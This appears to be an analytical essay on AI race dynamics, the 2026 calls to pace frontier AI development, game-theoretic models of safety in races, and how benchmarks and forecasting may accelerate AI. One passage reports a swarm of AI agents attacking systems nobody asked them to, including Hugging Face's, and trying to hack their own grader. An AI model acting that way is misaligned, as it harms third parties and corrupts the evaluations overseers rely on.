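In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, four games to one. In May 2017 it beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in China. Two months later, China's government published a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. In *AI Superpowers* (2018), the investor Kai-Fu Lee called AlphaGo's victories China's Sputnik moment, after the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in 1957.

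This story is weaker than its timing suggests. Chinese ministries had already issued a three-year AI plan in May 2016, only two months after Lee Sedol's defeat, and the search company Baidu opened an AI laboratory in Silicon Valley in 2014. AlphaGo probably helped officials who already wanted to spend more on AI to get their way. They learned from it that AI was powerful, but almost nothing about its dangers, because a Go program can't hurt anyone.

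The plan also did not start a sprint towards AGI. Almost a decade later, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, conclude that China does not appear bent on racing to superintelligence, even though many Americans believe a race is under way. If that conclusion is right, the United States could be repeating its mistake about Germany, except that China, unlike Germany, has plenty of time to notice and respond.

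A successful product has prompted a faster reaction than any board game. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, managers at Google declared a "code red", and Baidu presented its own chatbot in March 2023. Both companies could see what was at stake without a forecast, because millions of people were already using a rival's product.

*Situational Awareness*, which the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024, is the best-known attempt to explain the stakes in advance. Aschenbrenner, who soon also ran an investment fund, argued that AGI by 2027 was strikingly plausible, that superintelligence could soon follow, and that it would decide the military balance between the United States and China. He also said that controlling superhuman AI was an unsolved problem and that the leading laboratories were easy targets for spies. But he saw an American lead as the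 way to deal with these dangers, because a country well ahead could slow down without losing its lead.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write that Aschenbrenner's essay was reportedly influential among American policymakers. Five months after it appeared, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The main evidence that the essay influenced this recommendation is that it came first, and the commission, whose job is to look for threats from China, might have made the recommendation anyway. The essay also can't have caused much of the more than $200 billion in capital investments that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft made in 2024, much of it for AI. More plausibly, the essay convinced some officials that AI was a contest between states that would be decided within a few years, which they would not have concluded from a company's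 sales figures.

*AI 2027* (April 2025) reached even more senior readers. In this month-by-month scenario, Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors imagine an American company that automates its own AI research while a Chinese competitor steals its model. In one ending, the leaders keep racing and AI wipes out humanity, while in the other they slow down and humanity survives. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that the scenario predicts a race but doesn't recommend one.

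Vice President JD Vance said in a *New York Times* interview in May 2025 that he had read *AI 2027*. Asked whether the United States might pause if AI became too dangerous, he said he didn't know, and worried that China would carry on and leave Americans at the mercy of its AI. He understood the warning but still feared losing. In China, media reports often concentrated on the technical forecast and left out the fictional Chinese company and its race with the Americans, so at least in public, the part of the story most likely to provoke a response was often missing.

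The American policy of winning the AI race predates *AI 2027*. President Trump ordered the administration's AI Action Plan in January 2025, more than two months before *AI 2027* appeared, and the plan came out in July with "Winning the Race" in its title. Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, has since turned to ways of slowing down. Its *How to pace the US frontier* proposes American regulation, and follows a longer plan for an international agreement.

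### The calls for pacing in 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI models became much better at helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. This made AI look both more valuable and more dangerous. It gave companies that want to win a reason to hurry, because a small lead could quickly grow, and gave people who worry about losing control of AI a reason to slow down.

On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Fortune (2026) counted more than 1,200 signatures a day later, including those of Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. Fist and Khan report that the letter asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development." It did not ask anyone to slow down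 yet. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains that the companies could see they might soon need to slow down, but none thought it could do so alone.

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and called for slower progress now. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because it was getting better at building better AI. His second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents also tried to hack the program that was grading them. They did little economic damage, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could be capable of taking over the entire internet.

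He proposed three steps:

- Each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law stood in the way.
- The United States and its allies would seek an agreement with authoritarian governments, as far as they could check that it was kept.

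Amodei thought that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. He had seen little point in a similar call in 2023, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. Better knowledge of AI's abilities had therefore moved him towards restraint. The attack on Hugging Face seems to have had the same effect on others. Mowshowitz says in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that he had opposed forcing companies to slow down until the attack.

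According to Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), Altman, Hassabis and Musk soon supported the idea of pacing. This was as close as the field had come to shared situational awareness, since the heads of competing companies had publicly acknowledged the danger and each knew that the others had too. But they had not made an agreement, and Amodei had acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support. Competition law protects customers from companies that agree to offer less, and a joint slowdown for safety can look very similar.

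Trump, meanwhile, seemed to draw a different lesson from AI's progress. Rendall and colleagues quote his slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" On 29 September he and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip-maker Nvidia. The companies agreed to four layers of control: monitoring of their models' abilities and behaviour, an internal team to check that the monitoring works, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee all of it.

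None of these layers limits how fast a company may develop AI. The accord is voluntary, though Trump described it as morally binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) quotes Amodei telling reporters that it was only "a start". On the same day, OpenAI unveiled a set of more independent AI products, and a leaked prospectus showed that Anthropic hoped for a valuation of more than $2 trillion while warning investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Investors were still funding AI because of news about its value, even though news of its danger had led to inspections.

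The results abroad were mixed. After Trump and President Xi Jinping held a summit in September, the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. But on 2 October The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that he had turned down calls for closer cooperation. His policy of winning the race was more than a year old by then, so the warnings of 2026 can't have created it, though they had not yet changed it.

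On 30 November, less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced that the company had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment (how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend). The company would also try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the field before using it to improve later ones. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" given that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

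This is the clearest case so far of a company slowing down because it was aware of danger. Amodei said that no security incident had forced the delay. Commercial motives could partly explain it, since the theft of a model would also hurt the company financially, and a company that has just sold shares on its reputation for care has reason to look careful. But a company that thought only about the race would be very unlikely to accept a six-week delay. Amodei still rejects a full stop, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first.

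Whether other companies follow depends on how they weigh profit against danger. Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that can each choose a speed, from a complete pause to full speed, while safety research advances at a steady rate. When the leading firm's AI gets ahead of what safety research can handle, both firms face a continuing risk of a disaster that would end their profits for good. They race if this risk is low and pace themselves if it is high. At levels in between, they may do either, depending on what each expects the other to do.

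Suppose the two firms are level, and their profits will grow by 10% a year if both race but by 5% if both keep to the speed of safety research. The model's formulas then imply that both do better by racing unless racing brings a risk of disaster above about 5% a year. If both growth rates doubled because AI turned out to be more valuable, the firms would do better by racing at any risk up to about 10% a year. They accept such large risks because the model counts only their own lost profits. Firms that also cared about the harm to everyone else would be more willing to hold back.

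Fudenberg and Koh also find that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can keep new abilities hidden until they release a product. A firm that breaks its word can then build a longer lead before its rival can react.

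## How knowing a rival's progress changes the safety of a race

Openness seems to reduce the danger of hidden progress, but it can also show two labs that they are almost level, which is when each has the most to gain from cutting back on safety. Formal models of races differ on which effect is larger, mainly because they make different assumptions about how likely a small lead is to win and whether competitors can respond to each other.

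### One choice and one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) presents the best-known of these models. In the two-team version, the teams compete to build a powerful and dangerous technology. Each team's capability, x, is a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 to 1. Safety slows a team down, so its performance is x − s, and the team with the higher performance wins. The winner uses the technology, which causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

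A team gets 1 if it wins without a disaster, and both teams get 0 if there is a disaster. If its rival wins without a disaster, the team gets 1 − η, where η measures enmity. At η = 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at η = 1, it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster. The examples below use η = 0.9, which describes bitter rivals.

μ determines how much a team can make up for low capability by cutting corners on safety. A team that drops all its safety precautions adds 1 to its performance, which is enough to close any gap between the teams if μ is 1, but only half of the widest possible gap if μ is 2.

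If neither team knows its own capability or its rival's, a team that cuts its safety s by a small amount δ raises its chance of winning by δ/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth ηs, so the expected gain is ηsδ/μ. The cut also adds a risk δ of disaster in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway, an expected loss of δ/2. The gain and loss are equal when s = μ/(2η).

If each team knows only its own capability, a strong team can choose more safety than a weak one, and the formula becomes s = x/(1 + η). A team's performance is then ηx/(1 + η), so cutting safety by δ lets it overtake any rival whose capability is higher than its own by up to δ(1 + η)/η. The chance of facing such a rival is that amount divided by μ, and overtaking is again worth ηs, so the expected gain is δ(1 + η)s/μ. The team would have won anyway with probability x/μ, so the extra risk lowers its expected payoff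 by δx/μ. Setting the gain equal to this loss gives the formula.

If both capabilities are public, only the gap between them matters. To overtake a leader whose safety is s, the laggard must lower its own safety to s − gap. Winning this way is worth s − gap to the laggard, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − η)s. The two are equal when s = gap/η, which is the highest safety the leader can choose without tempting the laggard to overtake.

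In all three formulas, safety cannot exceed 1. The risk of disaster is one minus the winner's average safety. For example, when μ is 1 and each team knows only its own capability, the stronger team wins and has an average capability of 2/3. Its average safety is (2/3)/1.9 = 0.35, so the risk of disaster is 65%. If both capabilities are public, the average gap between them is 1/3, so the winner's average safety is about (1/3)/0.9 = 0.37 and the risk is 63%.

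| Range of capability (μ) | Risk if nobody knows capabilities | Risk if each team knows its own | Risk if both are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 65% | 63% |
| 1.44 | 20% | 49% | 49% |
| 2 | 0% | 30% | 38% |
| 4 | 0% | 8% | 21% |

In every row, the race is safest when teams know nothing about their own or their rival's capability. A team that learns it is weak knows it will probably lose unless it skimps on safety, whereas a team that knows nothing expects an even chance of winning and has less reason to take that risk. Learning about the rival as well makes the race slightly safer when μ is 1 and more dangerous when μ is above 1.44.

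The effect reverses because disasters come mostly from contests between two weak teams when capabilities are private, but from contests between closely matched teams when they are public. As the range of capability (μ) widens, contests between two weak teams become rare faster than close contests do. Doubling μ from 2 to 4 cuts the risk to a quarter of its previous level when capabilities are private, but only to a little over half when they are public.

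The risk in a single race can be far from these averages. With public capabilities and μ = 2, there is a 30% chance that the gap is at least 0.9, in which case the leader chooses full safety and there is no risk. But if the gap is only 0.1, the risk is 89%. For someone with a rough idea of how close two real competitors are, that gap matters more than the average.

When teams are less hostile, the race is safer and openness matters less. If η is 0.5 and μ is 2, the risk is 19% when each team knows only its own capability and 23% when both teams' capabilities are public.

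### When the stronger team can lose

A team can be ahead and still lose, because research depends partly on luck. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds this to the model through decisiveness, m, which measures how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. The leader's chance is 1/(1 + e^(−m × lead)). With a lead of 0.1, that is 52% if m is 1, 65% if m is 6 and 95% if m is 30. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, m is in effect infinite, so the leader always wins.

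Low decisiveness makes every version of the race safer, because a team gains less by cutting corners. The effect is strongest for close rivals who know that they are close. The model's equations imply that two teams with equal, publicly known capabilities each choose a safety level of 2/(mη), up to a maximum of 1. With η = 0.9, the risk is 93% if m is 30, 63% if m is 6 and 26% if m is 3. If m is below about 2.2, both teams are completely safe.

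When capabilities are private, much of the risk comes from weak teams that suspect they are behind, and these teams change their behaviour more slowly as m falls. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore find that public knowledge is riskier than private knowledge only when m is high. In their main example, where μ is 1.44 and η is 0.9, public knowledge becomes riskier above about m = 6. Secrecy loses its advantage again at the extreme where the better team always wins, since the table gives a 49% risk in both cases.

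They suggest that m is low early in a technology's development, when nobody knows which approach will work, and rises as the remaining steps become clear. For example, physicists were still publishing important results on nuclear fission in 1939, when nobody knew whether a bomb would need kilograms or tonnes of uranium. American scientists began to hide their results around 1940, as a bomb began to look more achievable. On this view, openness about progress helps early in a race but is dangerous near the end.

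Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a model by Stafford and colleagues in which a wider gap between rivals raises the risk when enmity is high and lowers it when enmity is low.

### Missiles, Sputnik and South Africa's bombs

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their results with four historical cases, one for each combination of a wide or narrow gap and public or private capabilities.

The missile gap is an example of a gap that seemed wide because capabilities were private. In October 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev said his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The United States had no good way to check. Its air force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead and could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959, so the United States hurried to build its own. By 1961, when it learned the truth, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

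In the model, a team that thinks it is weak cuts corners when it can't see its rival's progress, but gives up if it can see that the rival is far ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union might have prevented the race by giving credible evidence of its capabilities. Such evidence would have revealed Soviet weakness and might also have calmed the Americans. But the United States had built more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, most of them after it knew it was ahead. False beliefs about the Soviet arsenal can explain why the build-up started much better than how large it became.

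Sputnik is their example of a narrow gap that becomes public. President Eisenhower had given speed a low priority in the American satellite programme until the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in October 1957. He then pushed the programme forward. An American launch failed in December, and the first American satellite reached orbit at the end of January 1958, less than four months after Sputnik.

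This fits the prediction that competitors speed up when they see that they are close. But Khrushchev's boast and Sputnik came in the same month, and the rocket that launched Sputnik was a version of the Soviet long-range missile. The model predicts opposite reactions to a wide gap and a narrow one, and in October 1957 American officials couldn't tell which they faced, so it would have been hard to use the model to predict their response in advance.

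South Africa illustrates a narrow gap that stays private. It worked on nuclear weapons in secret from 1971, completed its first in 1979, had six by 1990 and then dismantled them. The United States was suspicious enough to stop exporting nuclear fuel there, but no rival began a weapons programme in response. Emery-Xu and colleagues credit secrecy with preventing a race.

South Africa is the weakest of the cases because it had nobody to race. None of its neighbours was close to building a bomb, and the superpowers already had thousands. Secrecy may well have protected the programme from sanctions or an attack, but that is a different benefit from making a race safer.

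The last case is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Countries such as Argentina and Brazil could build bombs, but they know how far behind they would start and have chosen not to. The known gap is only part of the explanation, because the treaty also gives them access to civilian nuclear technology, and a country that broke it could expect severe retaliation. The four cases show how the model could apply to real events, but they are too few and too open to other explanations to test it.

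### When competitors can respond

In the models so far, each team chooses its safety once and can't change it when its rival does something unexpected. Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing lets two firms change speed at any time. They risk disaster only while at least one of them has advanced past a safety threshold. Safety research raises this threshold at a constant rate, which is a fraction g of a firm's full speed.

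Take again the case in which profits grow by 10% a year if both firms race and by 5% if both pace. If both slow down, each firm's profit growth falls by 5 percentage points, but a firm that slows down alone loses more. If g is 0.5, and full-speed development raises a firm's own profits by 20% a year and lowers its rival's by 10%, a firm that slows down alone loses half of the 20%, or 10 points.

If the risk from racing is below 5% a year, the firms can't keep pacing permanently. Between 5% and 10%, racing and pacing are both equilibria, so each firm does what it expects the other to do. Above 10%, pacing is the only equilibrium, because a firm in the lead would slow down for a while even if its rival never did.

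(These figures assume that the risk is the same however far the firms are above the threshold. In the general version it can grow with the distance.)

Faster safety research makes pacing easier, because the firms then give up less speed. If g rose to 0.8, the two cut-offs would fall from 5% and 10% to 2% and 4%. But a race is still possible even with very fast safety research.

In a pacing equilibrium, the leader holds back while the follower develops at full speed. Once they are level, they advance together at the speed of safety research. This works only if the leader doesn't start too far above the safety threshold. Otherwise, waiting for safety research to catch up would mean a long period without growth while the risk of disaster remained, so the leader prefers to keep racing. Firms that wait too long to agree on a pace may therefore no longer want to do so.

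Hidden progress does more harm to pacing when each firm's newest models stay hidden longer before release, and less when racing is riskier. In the example above, suppose the firms also discount future profits by 15% a year. If racing carries a 6% annual risk, the equations imply that the firms can sustain pacing with a delay of up to about two years. At 5.5%, the limit is only about one year, and at 10% or more they can sustain pacing with any delay. These limits are long because the example's profits grow slowly. If every rate were ten times as high, the two-year limit would shrink to about two and a half months. AI companies' progress looks much more like this faster case.

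Shortening the delay makes pacing possible in more cases, but firms that expect each other to race may still race. In the model, hidden AI creates no risk until its developer releases it. Many people worry most about AI that companies use internally to build better AI, so the model probably understates the harm that hidden work can do.

This result is the opposite of the high-decisiveness result because the firms learn something different and can do more with it. In the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, a team learns from public information how far ahead its rival is, and can use this only to decide how much to skimp on safety. In the pacing model, a firm learns whether its rival has kept to the agreed speed, and will speed up too if it hasn't. The rival knows this, so it has much less reason to speed up.

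### Slow news and mistrust

Seeing a rival's behaviour quickly can still do harm if the competitors don't trust each other. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can only race or stop, and can't restart once they stop. Racing carries a risk of disaster, which disappears when both have stopped. If each firm sees at once when the other stops, and both know the other is rational, the race ends no later than the point at which a firm would stop even if its rival's technology were not advancing.

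If news of a stop arrives late, the firm that stopped first falls behind and meanwhile remains exposed to the risk its rival creates. In one of the paper's examples, two racing firms would suffer a disaster after an average of one unit of time, say a year. If each firm is certain that the other is rational, an equilibrium in which both race forever is possible only when news of a stop takes more than 15 years on average to arrive. If news arrives faster than that, every equilibrium ends with both firms stopping.

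The firms become much more sensitive to delay when they doubt each other. Suppose each thinks there is only an 8% chance that its rival is rational, and otherwise expects it to race whatever happens. Stopping together would be worth more than eight times as much as racing to disaster, so even this small chance can be enough. The effect of faster news is then surprising:

| Average delay before a firm learns that its rival has stopped | What two rational firms can do |
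|---|---|
| More than about 28 months | Both can stop at once, or both can race until disaster |
| Between about 7 and 28 months | Both race until disaster |
| Less than about 7 months | Stopping is possible again, and the chance that they race forever is limited |

When firms learn of each other's actions only after a long delay, a firm that wants to stop has to trust its rival to stop at the same time, because waiting for proof would mean years of extra risk. A shorter delay makes waiting less risky, so each firm would rather keep racing until it sees the other stop, and neither stops. A firm becomes willing to stop first only when the delay is shorter still, because a rational rival will then soon follow.

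This is a serious reason not to assume that each small improvement in monitoring makes a race safer. But it depends heavily on the assumption that a firm that stops can never restart. A real company can pause for a few weeks, see whether its rivals do the same, and resume if they don't, so it risks much less by pausing first. Fudenberg and Koh note that if stopping were reversible, the threat of restarting could support either an earlier stop or a longer race.

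### An experiment on falling behind

Evidence about how people behave in such races is scarce. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an online experiment with 471 recruits and analyses the choices of 338 of them, from 172 pairs. Each player represented a company in a technology race against one other player. In every round they chose Safe, which moved them forward 1 step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and usually paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

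The player with the most steps won a £2 prize, and tied players split it. But a winner who had played Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Players could always see their rival's last choice, progress and accumulated risk.

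Both of the researchers' preregistered predictions failed. Players were no safer when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, choosing Unsafe about 56% of the time in both groups. Their willingness to take risks in a separate gambling task also didn't predict how often they chose Unsafe. In a group added later, with a maximum risk of 10%, players chose Unsafe 64% of the time.

After seeing that their predictions had failed, the researchers ran an exploratory analysis, which produced the findings that gave the paper its title. The clearest result is that players copied each other. In a simple statistical model, the odds of a player choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so. The analysis can't prove that one choice caused the next, but the pattern was strong and appeared in every version of the model that included the rival's previous choice.

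The evidence about falling behind is much weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, the odds that a player chose Unsafe were about a quarter lower for each extra step of lead. This result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant in a model that left out the player's first-round choice (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves, a larger lead was associated with higher odds of choosing Unsafe. In the simple model, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe.

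Fernández Domingos and Han never hid anyone's progress, so they did not test whether secrecy is safer. A setback also hurt only the player who suffered it, whereas an AI disaster could hurt everyone. Still, the copying supports one assumption of the pacing model, that competitors respond to their rivals' actions as well as their positions in the race. It also suggests that visible restraint could spread the same way visible recklessness does.

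### Which assumptions fit AI

AI companies release new AI systems every few months and adjust their plans when rivals do. The pacing model, which assumes repeated choices, therefore describes ordinary competition between them much better than the model with a single choice of safety. The single-choice model could become more realistic near the end of the race, if one company's AI became so good at improving itself that its rivals never got another chance to respond.

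It is harder to judge how decisive a lead is. A company a few months behind can still earn a lot of money today, and customers can switch to it when it releases a better model. But people who expect rapid self-improvement often think that even a small lead will soon be decisive. If companies act on that belief, they will behave as though m is high, even if it isn't.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) calculates how much this could matter. In his main example, three labs race from AI that can automate programming to AI that outperforms the best human experts in every field. A year's head start multiplies a lab's odds of beating a rival to the main commercial prize by 2.5. The labs finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a head start matters half as much, they take about 29 months and the chance of catastrophe falls to 49%. If it matters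 twice as much, they take less than 15 months and the chance rises to 81%.

Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, so they are assumptions rather than findings. The differences between the cases are more informative. They suggest that changing what the winner gets could matter as much as changing what competitors know. Having two labs instead of three lowers the chance of catastrophe to 53%, and having four or five raises it to 81%. Most of the other models include only two competitors, but at least five American companies are building frontier AI.

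The assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster fits AI badly, since a company in third place can also lose control of a dangerous system. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's safety affect the risk too, both teams become less careful, because each gets less of the benefit of its own caution. In the first row of the table above, the risk of disaster when nobody knows any capabilities rises from 44% to 69% if the winner's and loser's safety matter equally.

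The leading American companies already know that their race is close, because anyone can test their public models. Publishing a more precise ranking probably wouldn't alarm them much. They know far less about each other's unreleased models and current training, which they would need to know about to tell whether a rival was keeping to an agreed pace. The United States and China are more hostile to each other than these companies are, and know less about each other, so news that the gap between them was smaller than expected could do more harm.

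When researchers learn of a rival's new result, they learn that something is possible and often get a hint about how to do it. Most of these models also leave this out and assume that competitors learn only how far along the rival is. Gan considers the extreme case, in which every lab publishes all its capability findings at once. No lab can then get ahead, so none gains by rushing, and each bears the full risk that its research adds. The labs slow down to the pace they would have chosen together, which lengthens the 18 months to 69 and cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 6%.

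In practice, labs would publish their findings late and incompletely, and each delay or omission would again give some lab a head start. Foreign competitors could also use the findings, a possibility the model leaves out. Openness about findings is therefore much riskier than openness about pace. A lab can let outsiders check how much computing power it is using for research, or when it started a training run, without telling them how its newest AI system works.

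The best time to start such checks is probably before a small lead seems decisive, since restraint is easier then in all the models. It is less clear what companies should do if the race later reaches that point. Showing two rivals that they are level could then make both of them reckless, but letting them hide their work would make it easier for either one to pull far ahead.

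## How measuring and forecasting AI can speed it up

Better measurements and forecasts of AI can speed up its development even if companies aren't reacting to rivals. A good test shows researchers what their models still get wrong, and a graph of rising performance can lead investors to pay for more chips. People who become good at forecasting AI may decide to build it or bet on it. Methods that help AI reason about world events may also make it more capable in general. There are examples of each, but it is much harder to show that any of them brought very powerful AI noticeably closer.

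### Tests that developers can train on

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a way to score the answers. Reinforcement learning, a standard way to improve AI models, also requires tasks and a way to score the answers. A model attempts each task many times, and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. Anyone who writes hard problems that a computer can grade has therefore also written possible training material. A developer that keeps a benchmark out of training can still use the scores to choose between versions of a model.

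FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, caused an argument for this reason. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, announced it in November 2024. Epoch's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the problems and owned them. OpenAI also had the solutions to all but 50 problems, which Epoch was setting aside for independent tests. Epoch had needed OpenAI's permission to reveal that the company was involved, and many of the contributing mathematicians hadn't known.

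An OpenAI researcher said that the company had not used the FrontierMath problems to guide the development of its o3 model. The problems were certainly useful for publicity, since OpenAI announced in December 2024 that o3 had solved about 25% of them, when no earlier model had solved more than 2%. Anthropic's and Google's models also improved very quickly at mathematics, though neither company owned the problems, so FrontierMath probably explains little of OpenAI's progress.

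Measuring AI agents can also require some work on building them. In November 2023 Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work then called Open Philanthropy, invited proposals for new benchmarks for agents. It reports that testers have since used several of these benchmarks on leading models before release, as a safety funder would want. But the podcast Nonlinear quotes Max Nadeau, who presented the grants, explaining that benchmark builders often have to put some work into a capable agent to show what existing models can do. He expected most of the effort to go into measurement.

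### A graph and the money behind it

METR, a nonprofit of about 30 people in Berkeley, produces one of the most widely shared measurements of AI progress. Its researchers timed expert programmers on software tasks and then gave the same tasks to AI agents. An agent's time horizon is how long a person takes to do the longest tasks the agent can complete reliably. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) reports that time horizons had been doubling about every seven months, but every three to four months by April 2026.

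In METR (2026), one of the method's main authors warns that many people overstate its precision and draw conclusions the evidence doesn't support. For example, a long time horizon doesn't mean an AI system can work alone for that long. But the graph reaches many more people than the warnings do. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes Zhengdong Wang, an engineer at Google DeepMind, who calls the graph many people's first introduction to the case that AI will be a big deal.

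According to The Star, OpenAI and Anthropic have fought to beat each other's time horizons on METR's graph, and companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres and chips in the hope of keeping the line rising. The competition for scores is plausible, but the claim about spending is much weaker, because companies also need chips to serve paying customers and would have bought many without the graph. A better test would be to compare share prices or spending plans just before and after METR published a surprising score.

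Moore's law is a forecast that became a target. In the 1960s Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling at a steady rate. Chip-makers and their suppliers came to use his prediction as a schedule, so each knew what the others would need and when. A METR researcher has argued that this hasn't happened with time horizons. If it had, companies would be asking METR how to make their models better agents, and they would be planning to reach a particular time horizon by a certain date. An employee of a leading AI company added that ordinary customers don't know or care about these scores.

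Measurements can also discourage investment. In 2025 METR ran a randomised trial in which software developers thought AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but the tools had made them 19% slower. Sceptics used the result as proof that AI coding was mostly hype. In early 2026 METR estimated that the tools now made developers about 20% faster. A group that publishes whatever it finds will sometimes discourage investment, but most of its findings will encourage it while AI keeps improving this quickly.

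Some forecasters invest in AI themselves. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote *Situational Awareness*, started an investment fund with the same name. By mid-2025 it managed more than $1.5 billion, mostly in companies that would profit from AI's growth, such as chipmakers and power suppliers. When a fund buys shares from another investor, the company receives nothing, but a higher share price makes it cheaper for the company to raise money later. The sum of $1.5 billion is less than 1% of what Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together invested in 2024, so the fund's contribution would have been relatively small even if all of that money had gone directly into data centres.

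### From forecasting to building

In April 2025 Tamay Besiroglu, who had co-founded Epoch AI to study where AI was heading, announced Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. Dyos (2025), in *A tech founder is getting skewered online*, reports that two other Epoch researchers, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, joined it. To show the size of the market, the company noted on its website that the world's workers earn about $60 trillion a year. The head of the campaign group PauseAI US called Besiroglu a traitor. Another critic thought the move nearly confirmed that Epoch's research had been feeding directly into the development of leading AI models.

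Mechanize makes simulated workplaces, benchmarks and grading systems, which developers can use to both test and train AI agents. Its founders' experience of measuring AI was therefore directly useful for improving it. They also kept a backer in Nat Friedman, the former head of the software site GitHub, who had paid for a pilot version of FrontierMath and later invested in Mechanize.

In August 2026, SiliconANGLE reported that Google was discussing paying about $1.5 billion to license Mechanize's technology and hire some of its staff (*Google targets AI startup Mechanize's technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal*, 2026). Mechanize had only about 35 people (Dina, *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup*, 2026), so the proposed payment came to more than $40 million per employee. Google had completed the hiring deal by 12 September, and Besiroglu had been at Google DeepMind since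 August (IT之家, *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板*, 2026).

This is the best evidence among these cases that people who measure AI can help speed it up. Google's AI was behind Anthropic's and OpenAI's at programming, and Google evidently thought these people could help it catch up. Catching up would make the race closer, which is dangerous if a small lead is decisive. But other companies sell training environments too, and researchers with these skills could have gone into the industry without working at Epoch first.

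People also move from AI companies into measurement and forecasting. Beth Barnes, who runs METR, used to do safety research at OpenAI, and Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI before writing *AI 2027*. To know whether forecasting organisations are a net source of talent for the industry, someone would have to count the moves in both directions and judge what each person would otherwise have done.

### Reasoning methods with more than one use

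So far, AI forecasting has benefited from general AI more than it has contributed to it. Thinking Machines Lab's *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* explains that the most successful forecasting systems have run on general models such as Gemini 3 or GPT-5. The forecasting company Mantic has since begun training models specifically to predict events.

That kind of training could be useful well beyond forecasting. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, which is easy in mathematics and programming but hard in matters of judgement. Forecasting is an exception, because forecasts can eventually be checked against events. A model that learned from thousands of forecasting questions to weigh conflicting reports and notice its own overconfidence might also be better at choosing which AI experiment to run next. Or it might have learned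 a narrow skill that helps with little besides forecasting.

Chain of thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering, is one reasoning method that has certainly spread. Around 2020, users of early language models found that it helped with sums and puzzles. In 2024 OpenAI released o1, which it had trained to reason this way at length, and the other leading developers soon released similar models.

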